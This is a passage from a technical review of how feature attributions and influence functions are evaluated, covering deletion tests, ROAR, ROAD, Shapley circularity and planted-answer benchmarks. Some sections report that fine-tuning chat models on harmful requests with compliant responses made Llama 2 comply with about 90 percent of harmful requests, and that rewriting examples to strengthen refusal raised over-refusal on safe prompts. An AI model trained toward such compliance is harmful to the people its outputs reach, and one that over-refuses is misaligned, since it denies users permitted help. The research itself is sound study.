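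Strengthening refusal was harder. Rewriting the encouraging examples to refuse raised the HarmBench score only to 0.859. The same change cut the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses safe requests, from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.504. A developer who uses influence scores to choose which examples to rewrite still has to test the retrained model for side effects.

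The search may not need a large model. When Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's scores to choose abstention examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples still generally worked much better than rewriting random ones. The effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than with each model's own scores.

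## Tests that remove or replace input features

A lender can also test an explanation quickly by changing the input instead of retraining the model. If three features have the highest scores for a refused applicant, replacing their values with neutral ones should change the estimated risk more than replacing the values of three others. But the lender has to choose the neutral values, just as it has to choose values for unknown features when computing a Shapley value.

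### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek and colleagues popularized this kind of test for images in 2017 under the name *pixel-flipping*, though it is now usually called a *deletion test*. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the procedure as removing pixels from most to least relevant and recording the model's output after each step. An early, steep fall in the output suggests that the explanation identified what the model relied on. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues added the *insertion test*, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) explains that when outputs range from 0 to 1, a good explanation should have a deletion area near 0 and an insertion area near 1.

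For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two simpler measures in 2020. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the output when the top-scoring words are deleted, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only those words remain. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.3 without the five top words and 0.8 with only those five, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. An explanation scores well if comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low.

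All of these tests aim to measure faithfulness, which may not predict how useful an explanation is to people. They also use only the order of the scores, so two features with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same result as two with 0.51 and 0.49.

The result also depends on what the curve measures. In the earlier loan tree, the refused applicant's Shapley values were 20 for the application route and 40 for income. If the test starts from the reference applicant's entries, restoring income first moves the estimated risk from 10 to 90 percent and then to 70, while restoring the route first moves it from 10 to 70, where it stays. If the curve plots the estimated risk and a higher curve counts as better, income should come first. But Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the curves more generally, so that their height can also be the similarity between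 the altered and original outputs. With similarity as the measure, the route should come first, because restoring it alone reproduces the original estimate.

### Equal explanations with different results

Two small models show why an area means little by itself. Each has two features, both equal to 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The OR model returns 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the AND model returns 1 only if both are. If we take the area to be the average height of the curve, the results are:

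| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Deletion curve | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Deletion area | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Insertion curve | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Insertion area | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The two explanations are identical and exact, but the explanation of AND scores better on the deletion test and the explanation of OR scores better on the insertion test. The two features are interchangeable in each model, so every ranking produces the same curves, and the differences in area come entirely from the models.

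The text measures have the same problem. If we treat one feature as the top-scoring word, the OR model scores 0 on both measures, which is perfect sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness. The AND model scores 1 on both, which is perfect comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency. An area or a comprehensiveness score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other rankings for the same model and input, including a random one.

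### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. A model may misclassify a photograph with half its pixels blacked out, whether or not those pixels mattered to its original prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier that was right 76.68 percent of the time on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects was therefore still there, and the original model failed mainly because the altered images were unlike the ones it was trained on.

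Tests that remove or replace input features can make an explanation look better than it is. In the pixel-flipping results in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a network. A method that finds pixels where the network is vulnerable to such changes does well early in the test, even if those pixels had little to do with the original prediction.

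A better fill-in helps only partly. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues compared 11 fill-ins for images, including black, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels. None removed the information while keeping the image familiar to the model, and those that removed more information generally made the image less familiar. With most fill-ins, the model still confidently predicted a class when the image contained only the fill-in.

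Fill-ins from image generators look more natural but may restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues use the example of a model that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow, the generator will probably fill the gap with more snow, and the model's output will hardly change.

They also found that about 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, because insertion starts from a blank image. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, while the image was still largely intact. Deletion therefore relies less on unfamiliar images, but its ranking of explanation methods varied much more with the choice of fill-in.

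### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"). The tester uses the explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring ones with the average color, and trains new models from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new models' accuracy means a better explanation method. The fill-in is no longer unfamiliar input, because the new models were trained on images that contain it.

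Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five models on each. Removing the pixels chosen by three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Only methods that average squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, or take the variance of those gradients, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed.

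These results don't show that DeepSHAP misdescribes the model, because ROAR tests the data more than the original model. In the earlier example of a copied feature, the marginal Shapley values correctly give x₁ all the credit and its unused copy x₂ none. But if the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model learns to use x₂, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation fails the test. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

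Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model being explained, and that duplicated information can hide the effect of removing a feature. They suggest looking along the whole curve for the point where accuracy suddenly drops. This works less well for marginal scores, which rank a duplicate feature that the model doesn't use the same as features that carry no information.

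Negative scores cause another problem, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features that count against the right answer stay in the image. If every altered photograph of a cat retains the details that make it look like a dog, a model retrained on those photographs can learn to identify cats by those details. Accuracy then stays high even though the explanation correctly identified the evidence for each class.

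Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-scoring features and removing the rest. They then fine-tune only the model's last layer, so most of the original model stays unchanged. They compare this with the opposite procedure, which removes the features with the largest scores of either sign, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, expected gradients, a method in the SHAP software, scored 20.7 for a convolutional network and 15.6 for a transformer. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 and 3.3.

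Part of their case for this test is that integrated gradients scores best on three smaller data sets, as they expected from theory. But they expected this partly because integrated gradients compares the image with the same baseline that the test uses to replace features. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features and retraining the whole model, and found that this barely distinguished between methods.

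The shape of the removed area can matter more than its relevance to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared random pixels with a single random rectangle of the same total size, using photographs of birds. Neither choice depends on the model, yet the accuracy after retraining was very different:

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
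|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, but not a whole missing object such as a bird. Song and colleagues blurred the score maps of various methods, which makes the removed pixels clump together. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best in the original ROAR study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

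### Fill-ins that are harder to detect

Removing pixels can also reveal an image's class through the shape of the removed region. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, replacing them with one flat color leaves a bird-shaped patch, from which a retrained model can recognize the bird. Better explanations leave clearer outlines. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the outlines and found that they contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. Their paper, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), introduced *ROAD* as a remedy.

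ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, so the patch is harder to detect. The altered images are also closer to those the model was trained on, which reduces the need for retraining. The method remains in use. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, applies it to image classifiers and removes pixels only in order from most to least relevant, on the grounds that the opposite order gives the same results.

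Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, favors explanations that mark compact areas. Blurring the score maps improved their ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that averaging the neighbors of an isolated pixel nearly restores its original color, while the middle of a large patch is lost. ROAD therefore hides the outline of the removed pixels but keeps this bias.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

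*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly removed features, then uses the copy to test explanations of the original. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, the outlines of the removed features can't reveal the class during fine-tuning. The same copy can test every explanation method, so F-Fidelity takes much less computation than ROAR. In experiments on several kinds of data, it measured the quality of explanations better than earlier tests did.

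Fine-tuning still changes the model. If the original model used only x₁ and x₁ is missing from half the fine-tuning inputs, the copy will learn to use x₂ when x₁ is missing. An accurate explanation of the original may then fail when tested on the copy, as it did with ROAR. The effect should be smaller, though, because the copy starts from the original's parameters.

One way around this is to fine-tune the model first, then use and explain the fine-tuned version. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words. The fine-tuning made masked text a normal input for the model without lowering its performance on any of 16 data sets. A lender could do the same with a new model, but this doesn't help an applicant already refused by a model without this fine-tuning.

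### When the test and the explanation share a fill-in

Shapley values average the changes in a model's output when features are removed, so a removal test that replaces the missing features in the same way partly repeats the calculation it is supposed to check.

For a linear model, the removal test exactly repeats the Shapley calculation. For example, the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), with 0 as the fill-in, has Shapley values of 3 and 5, exactly the amounts by which the output falls when each feature is removed. Removing features from the highest score to the lowest therefore gives the lowest possible deletion curve. As in the LendingClub test by Chen and colleagues, no other ranking can score better than correct Shapley values, so the test can reveal only errors in computing them.

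The advantage disappears if the tester adds random noise to a feature instead of setting it to 0. The size of the effect then depends only on the feature's weight, so x₁ matters three times as much as x₂. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, setting features to 0 favors methods that multiply the slope by the input, while uniform noise favors methods that use the slope alone.

For models with interactions, using the same fill-in for the Shapley values and the test helps but doesn't guarantee that the Shapley ranking gets the best result. Consider x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ with all three features equal to 1 and 0 as the fill-in. The exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so x₃ ranks first. Deleting x₃ first gives outputs of 1.6, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting x₁ and then x₃ gives 1.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, which is better, because losing x₁ also makes x₂ useless. The Shapley ranking is still the best order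 for insertion.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much a matching fill-in improves Shapley values. They divided photographs into 25 patches and computed the patches' Shapley values with several fill-ins. The table compares these with other methods on two tests. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores 0. The first test removes patches in both orders and fills them in from neighboring pixels. The second removes the most influential patches first and fills them in with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

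| Method | Both orders, neighboring pixels | Most influential first, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best fill-in | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, average color | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff, which removes one patch at a time | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

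In the first test, the best Shapley values used the same fill-in as the test. Those that used average colors did worst among the Shapley versions but still beat every other method. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring because Shapley values' lead over other methods does not depend entirely on using the same fill-in as the test.

Shapley values had no clear lead in the second test, which filled in removed parts of the images with a diffusion model. The best Shapley version was only 0.01 ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards through the network in a single step, and the version that filled in average colors was 0.01 behind it. No Shapley version used the diffusion model as its fill-in, because the computation would have taken too long. Blücher and colleagues regard the diffusion model as the fill-in that best preserves reliable predictions, so the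 clear lead of Shapley values in the first test may not hold with more realistic images.

A circular test can still be useful. If an applicant wants to know what would happen with a particular reference applicant's entries in place of her own, the test should use that replacement. Circularity becomes a problem when someone uses the result to argue that Shapley values are more faithful in general.

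An explanation can also be fitted directly to the test. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce rankings with the best possible insertion and deletion areas. As expected from its training, it scored higher on faithfulness than competing methods. It also did well on some other measures, including whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters are randomized, so the training did not merely exploit one test. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the removal order with the best test result can itself serve as an explanation, similar to those produced by hiding parts of the image.

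### How rankings change with the setup

Blücher and colleagues also tested how much the best-ranked method depends on the details of the test. They combined five fill-ins, four patch sizes and two image classifiers into 40 setups, and in each they ranked six methods, not including Shapley values, plus a random order. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential patches first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible.

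The table shows three of the methods from best to worst in four of these tests.

| Fill-in | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from a random training image | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, gradients | Relevance propagation, gradients, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Relevance propagation, gradients, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, gradients |

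Changing either how removed features are filled in or the order of removal moves integrated gradients between first and last place. With the diffusion model, the two orders give different rankings even though the altered images look realistic, so reporting only one order, as *H-Sets* does, is risky.

Blücher and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by how quickly predictions fail when patches are removed at random. If a crude fill-in ruins predictions so fast that a random order has an area of 0.1, removing the most influential patches first can lower the area by at most 0.1, so good and bad explanations look much alike. Removing the least influential patches first can raise it by up to 0.9. With a realistic fill-in, the random area is larger, and removing the most influential patches first becomes the more informative test.

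They therefore subtract the area for the most-influential-first order from the area for the least-influential-first order. This *symmetric relevance gain* produced only seven different rankings across the 40 setups, and these differed only in the order of neighboring, low-ranked methods. It also correctly gives the OR and AND models 0, the same as a random order, because no order is better than another. Picard and colleagues tested the measure with more explanation methods and fill-ins and found that some instability remained.

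Researchers can often compute the symmetric relevance gain from existing insertion and deletion results. Inserting the most important features first gives the same curve as deleting the least important first, read backwards (*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, 2022). The gain therefore equals the insertion area minus the deletion area if both tests use the same fill-in. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so this equality does not hold for their results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average color of the data set for both tests, with curves of 100 steps.

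A developer can promote a method by choosing the setup in which it scores best, so a benchmark that uses only one way of filling in removed features and one removal order is weak evidence. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that developers can also build models whose explanations mislead people.

### Tests on language and sequence models

Benchmarks from 2026 use the same tests on models that read text or other sequences, where removing a feature means deleting or masking a token. *TabSHAP* (2026) applies a Shapley-style method to a language model that classifies records written out as text, such as personal details used to predict someone's income. Deleting the entries in order of their scores sharply reduced the model's confidence in its original answer. But the test compared this order with only two undemanding alternatives, a random order and one based on TreeSHAP scores for a separate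 boosted-tree model, which may rely on different entries from the language model. The test is also partly circular, because Shapley-style scores are themselves based on the effects of removing features.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 percent of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes, rather than how far that class's probability falls. One reason is that a test based on probabilities would be circular for Value Zeroing, which cancels a token's contribution inside the model and measures the effect on the prediction. In theory, no other method should score higher on such a test. Counting class changes weakens this advantage, but it ignores any fall in confidence that doesn't change the predicted class. In a two-class task, it would miss a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 but count one from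 0.51 to 0.49.

For models that read DNA, *Position* (2026) found that explanation quality varied widely between methods and tasks. Integrated gradients usually had the lowest deletion area. On two tasks, involving the proteins SP1 and TBP, every method had a deletion area close to 1, meaning that the model's confidence stayed high until almost the whole sequence was masked. The paper concludes that no method reliably identified the features behind these predictions.

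Another possibility is that many positions carry the same information, as in the OR model. The paper uses these two tasks because a model can solve them from the overall composition of the sequence. With such redundancy, the prediction would stay nearly the same until almost all of those positions were removed, in any order, so a deletion area near 1 could be the best that any explanation can achieve. To tell these cases apart, the testers would need to search for a removal order that lowers the output sooner.

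## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

The removal tests on DNA models did not show whether the explanations were bad or whether no explanation could have done better. Testers can avoid this problem by setting up the data or the model so that they know the right answer before computing any scores. For example, a lender could add 20 fraudulent applications to its file of old loans and check whether an influence function ranks them first for a new case of fraud. It is hard to make sure that the planted answer is the right one.

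### Harmful examples among harmless ones

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter chat models Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 harmful requests with responses that complied, mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. For each harmful response from a fine-tuned model, they checked whether the training examples with the highest influence scores were harmful.

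They compared several influence methods, including LiSSA, with a simpler method that uses no gradients and ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each is to that of the test example. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful and what share of the top 20 were. With a random ranking, both figures would on average equal the share of harmful examples in the data.

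| Model | Harmful share of data | LiSSA, top example | Representations, top example | LiSSA, top 20 | Representations, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 65.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 40.8% | 97.5% | 33.8% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 14.3% | 51.3% |
| Mistral | 50% | 82.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 98.4% |
| Mistral | 25% | 35.0% | 98.3% | 27.0% | 47.9% |
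| Mistral | 8% | 21.2% | 96.0% | 10.8% | 16.1% |

The fall from 95 to 0.3 percent on Llama 2 ended far below the 8 percent that random guessing would achieve, probably because a few harmless examples with very large gradients came first for almost every query. In the top 20 on Llama 2, LiSSA's share of harmful examples was 1.3 times the chance level when half the data were harmful and 1.8 times when 8 percent were. The method was therefore weak throughout, but it did not get worse relative to chance as harmful examples became rarer. The representation method also looks less impressive by this measure. On Mistral, with 8 percent harmful data, it found only about three of the 20 harmful examples.

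Influence methods also did badly on some other tasks. When Llama 2 learned ten kinds of sentence transformation, LiSSA's top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the query 15 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for representations. But for ten kinds of arithmetic problem, LiSSA's figure was 98 percent, compared with 100 percent for representations.

The main objection to these tests is that Li and colleagues assumed the examples in the matching category were the most influential. They have good evidence that the harmful examples mattered as a group, since Llama 2 complied with 0.48 percent of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and with 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. But this doesn't show that every harmful example affected a given response more than any harmless one did.

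An influence score estimates how a training example affects the loss on the whole response, and most of a long response is wording and layout that come after the model has started to comply. For a request for insider trading instructions, one influence method gave the highest score to an example about ways to recycle paper. Both responses were numbered lists, so the recycling example may really have made the harmful response more likely. The researchers would have had to retrain the model without that example to find out.

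They retrained models on the examples that each method selected. For the sentence transformations and an emotion recognition task, the examples selected by representations produced more accurate models. This shows that those examples made a better training set, but not that representations predict the effect of removing an example. A method that kept selecting the same few examples would do badly on this test even if its scores for them were right.

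Li and colleagues blame the failures partly on the definition of influence, because changes in parameters need not match changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as the distance. Two changes of equal distance can have opposite effects on the query, so the equal distances are not evidence against the definition.

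Their argument about approximation error is better, but it also has a gap. They fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and they argue that the Hessian then has so few curved directions that damping dominates it, which reduces the influence score to little more than a comparison of gradients. But even if few directions are curved, light damping hardly affects one that is strongly curved. Ignoring the Hessian would still greatly overstate the score of any example whose gradient lies along that direction.

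Still, in most of the study's tests, LiSSA gave almost the same results as plain gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian. The study is therefore mainly evidence against gradient similarity. It did not include EK-FAC, so it provides little evidence about how well a more accurate Hessian approximation could work.

### Splitting a corpus by grammar and by fact

Sindlinger and colleagues addressed the main objection by retraining a model to check that the planted answer was right. They trained one model on a whole text corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on only the sentences that lacked a certain property. Their queries were the test items that only the first model got right. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

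The models were of the GPT-2 type, with up to 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. In the grammar tests, the property was one of four phenomena, and each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
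- Wh-islands, which are limits on how questions can be formed: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

To focus the scores on the phenomenon, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the share of the top ten that had the property for gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. TrackStar and K-FAC are two of the approximations for large networks described earlier.

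| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

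K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. Sindlinger and colleagues call gradient similarity consistently the weakest method, but on wh-islands TrackStar was much worse.

In the second set of tests, the property was a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it preferred the right answer in each of three wordings. The researchers used only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data. A training sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned both names. For the model in the table, at most 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences were relevant, and for a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent were. TrackStar was the best method for facts.

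### How certain the answers were

The retraining check was less convincing for reflexives than for quantifiers and negative polarity items. Of the 1,000 test pairs for reflexives, the full model got 750 right and the model retrained without reflexive sentences got 499. Since 354 pairs went from right to wrong, about 103 must have gone from wrong to right. Removing every sentence with a reflexive can't have taught the model about reflexives, so these gains came from chance or side effects. Perhaps a similar number of the 354 losses had the same causes, in which case the removed sentences were not the right answer for those queries. For quantifiers and negative polarity items, only one pair each went from wrong to right.

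This problem is worse for the facts. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts and, by the same arithmetic, gained about 160. The other model lost 52 and gained about 30. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some gains to the removal of wrong alternatives. For example, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained each model with only one random seed, so they could not separate chance losses from real ones. The low figures for reflexives and facts therefore come from the tests with the least certain answers.

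The results for reflexives also depend on how the researchers measured which sentence a model preferred. They used total probability, which favors sentences with fewer tokens, and their models split "himself" into two tokens. When they adjusted for length, the set of queries changed and K-FAC's share of relevant sentences rose from 30 to 46 percent.

Models also had to prefer the right sentence by larger margins before a query counted as learned. K-FAC's top ten nearly always contained more relevant sentences for learned queries than for unlearned ones, as a causal score's should. But for reflexives and wh-islands, K-FAC found relevant sentences almost as often when the model had apparently learned nothing from them, so part of its success probably comes from resemblance between sentences.

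### A keyword search with a perfect score

Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. On reflexives, all of its top ten sentences were relevant, compared with 30 percent of K-FAC's. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on wh-islands and worse on everything else.

BM25 got a perfect score because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in words such as "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one search from the other leaves a search for "himself", and a sentence with that word almost always has a reflexive. The same subtraction hurts BM25's results on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", which finds many sentences that don't mention Paris. Without the subtraction, BM25 did much better on facts.

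BM25 does not use the model, so it would produce the same ranking for a model that had learned nothing. Its success shows that the top-ten share measures whether a method finds sentences of the right kind, which can be quite different from finding the sentences that changed the model.

The top-ten share also doesn't show whether a method ranks the relevant sentences correctly among themselves. In a small comparison with 16 queries per phenomenon, the researchers tested several versions of K-FAC that compressed the gradients differently. One version ordered the relevant sentences very differently from the others, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. Yet its top-ten share was never more than six percentage points below the best. A lender could accept this uncertainty when trying to learn which type of old loan mattered, but not when looking for a single bad record.

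### Partly relevant sentences

Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the grammar tests were related to the phenomenon being tested. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help the model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For negative polarity items, some of the sentences contained only a negation or only a polarity item.

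*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to rank training sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena, gives some reason to think that such sentences are not mistakes. Sentences that directly showed the phenomenon were more common among the 60,000 most influential than in the whole corpus, but most of the 60,000 did not show it. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential of these indirect sentences and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, the indirect sentences also shared fewer words with the test sentences than the direct ones did. The influence scores had therefore found useful sentences that a keyword search would tend to miss. The top-ten shares probably underestimate how many of the highest-ranked sentences affected the model, although removing thousands of sentences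 at once doesn't show which of them mattered.

For facts, only sentences that mentioned both names counted as relevant, which was a stricter definition than the retraining test could justify. In the Wikipedia model, 19 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both names and 66 percent mentioned only one. The second model was trained without many of the single-name sentences too, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned either name unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times. When the second model lost a fact, removing either kind of sentence could have been the cause.

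Some high-ranking sentences look like mistakes. About 22 percent had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that they scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

It is unclear how far these results apply to today's much larger models. As the amount of training data grew, reflexives made up a smaller share of the ten training examples K-FAC ranked highest, while related constructions became more common. If larger models learn even more from indirect evidence, it will be harder to define the right answer by splitting a corpus.

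### Simulated data with known coefficients

Researchers can test feature explanations on data generated from a formula, so that they know in advance which features matter. In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino published a simulation of this kind in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

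On each data set, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, and explained them with SHAP and three other methods. They compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking by the true weights. Over 500 runs, the rankings agreed almost perfectly when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Some of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

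Cickovic and Serafino took the true ranking of features from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained models. If a model learned the wrong weights, a perfect explanation of that model would count as a failure. Their experiment therefore can't show that these methods make it hard to tell which features drive a model's behavior, as they conclude.

Suppose the outcome is 3x₁ + 2x₂, and the two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A model that learned 2x₁ + 3x₂ would be wrong about which feature matters more, but its errors would amount to less than 1 percent of the variance in the outcome. An accurate explanation of this model would rank x₂ first, and the simulation would count that ranking as an error by SHAP. With a correlation of 0.2, the same mistake would produce errors of about 10 percent of the variance, and a model trained on 50,000 rows would be much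 less likely to make it. The wrong rankings may therefore come mainly from the minority of strongly correlated features, even though the blog post emphasizes the mild average correlation.

Linear regression can help separate the two kinds of error. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights closely unless some features are nearly interchangeable or the noise is very large. A marginal SHAP score for a linear model is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, so correlation between features doesn't affect the score. If SHAP ranks the features of a linear regression wrongly, then either the model learned the wrong weights or some features vary more than others. Comparing SHAP's ranking with both the fitted and the true weights would show which is the cause.

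Cickovic and Serafino suggest that conditional SHAP addresses some of the problem but is too hard to compute. It could well do worse on their own test, because it also assigns importance to correlated features that the formula doesn't use. They also suggest reporting scores for groups of related features and examining how the output changes when the inputs change, and neither approach has this drawback.

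The simulation is more relevant to an analyst who wants to know what causes defaults in general. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether an error comes from the model or the explanation. But a refused applicant needs to know what the lender's model did, including any mistakes.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test comparing three Shapley-based methods on boosted trees. The first averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores. The second, SAGE, divides up the model's performance instead of its output. The third, Shapley effects, measures importance for the output across the whole data set. With enough data, SAGE and Shapley effects usually identified all six relevant features, while SHAP rarely did.

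All the methods explained boosted trees that separated the two classes almost perfectly, so SHAP's worse result can't be due to poor predictions. SHAP may still have been right about the model. If the trees use an irrelevant feature in ways that change their output without improving it, SHAP should give that feature a score and SAGE should not.

### Known answers about the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, test explanations against what is true of the model rather than what is true of the data. They change one part of an input, measure how much the trained model's output changes, and treat that change as the right answer. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds, from which they can remove a wing or a beak. The training data for these tests include birds with missing parts, so the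 altered images resemble images the model was trained on.

The tests measured the overlap between each method's scores and the right answer, where 1 means the two are identical. KernelSHAP's overlap was 0.601 on a table with three features, 0.342 on the bird images and 0.007 on time series made from the birds' outlines. The time series had up to 1,251 steps, and KernelSHAP treated each step as a separate feature.

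The result for the table is weak evidence of KernelSHAP's accuracy, because the right answer there is the change in the output when one feature falls by a hundredth of its range, not a Shapley value. For example, in the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.2, 1), a small step in x₁ has twice the effect of the same step in x₂, so the right answer gives x₁ two thirds of the importance. With a baseline of 0, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used, the exact Shapley values are 0.4 and 1, so x₁ gets only 29 percent. The overlap between the Shapley values and the right answer is 0.62, close to KernelSHAP's actual score, even though the Shapley values are exact. Plain gradients scored 0.980 on the table, as expected of a method that measures the effect of small steps. The result on images may include real computing error, because KernelSHAP used only 25 samples.

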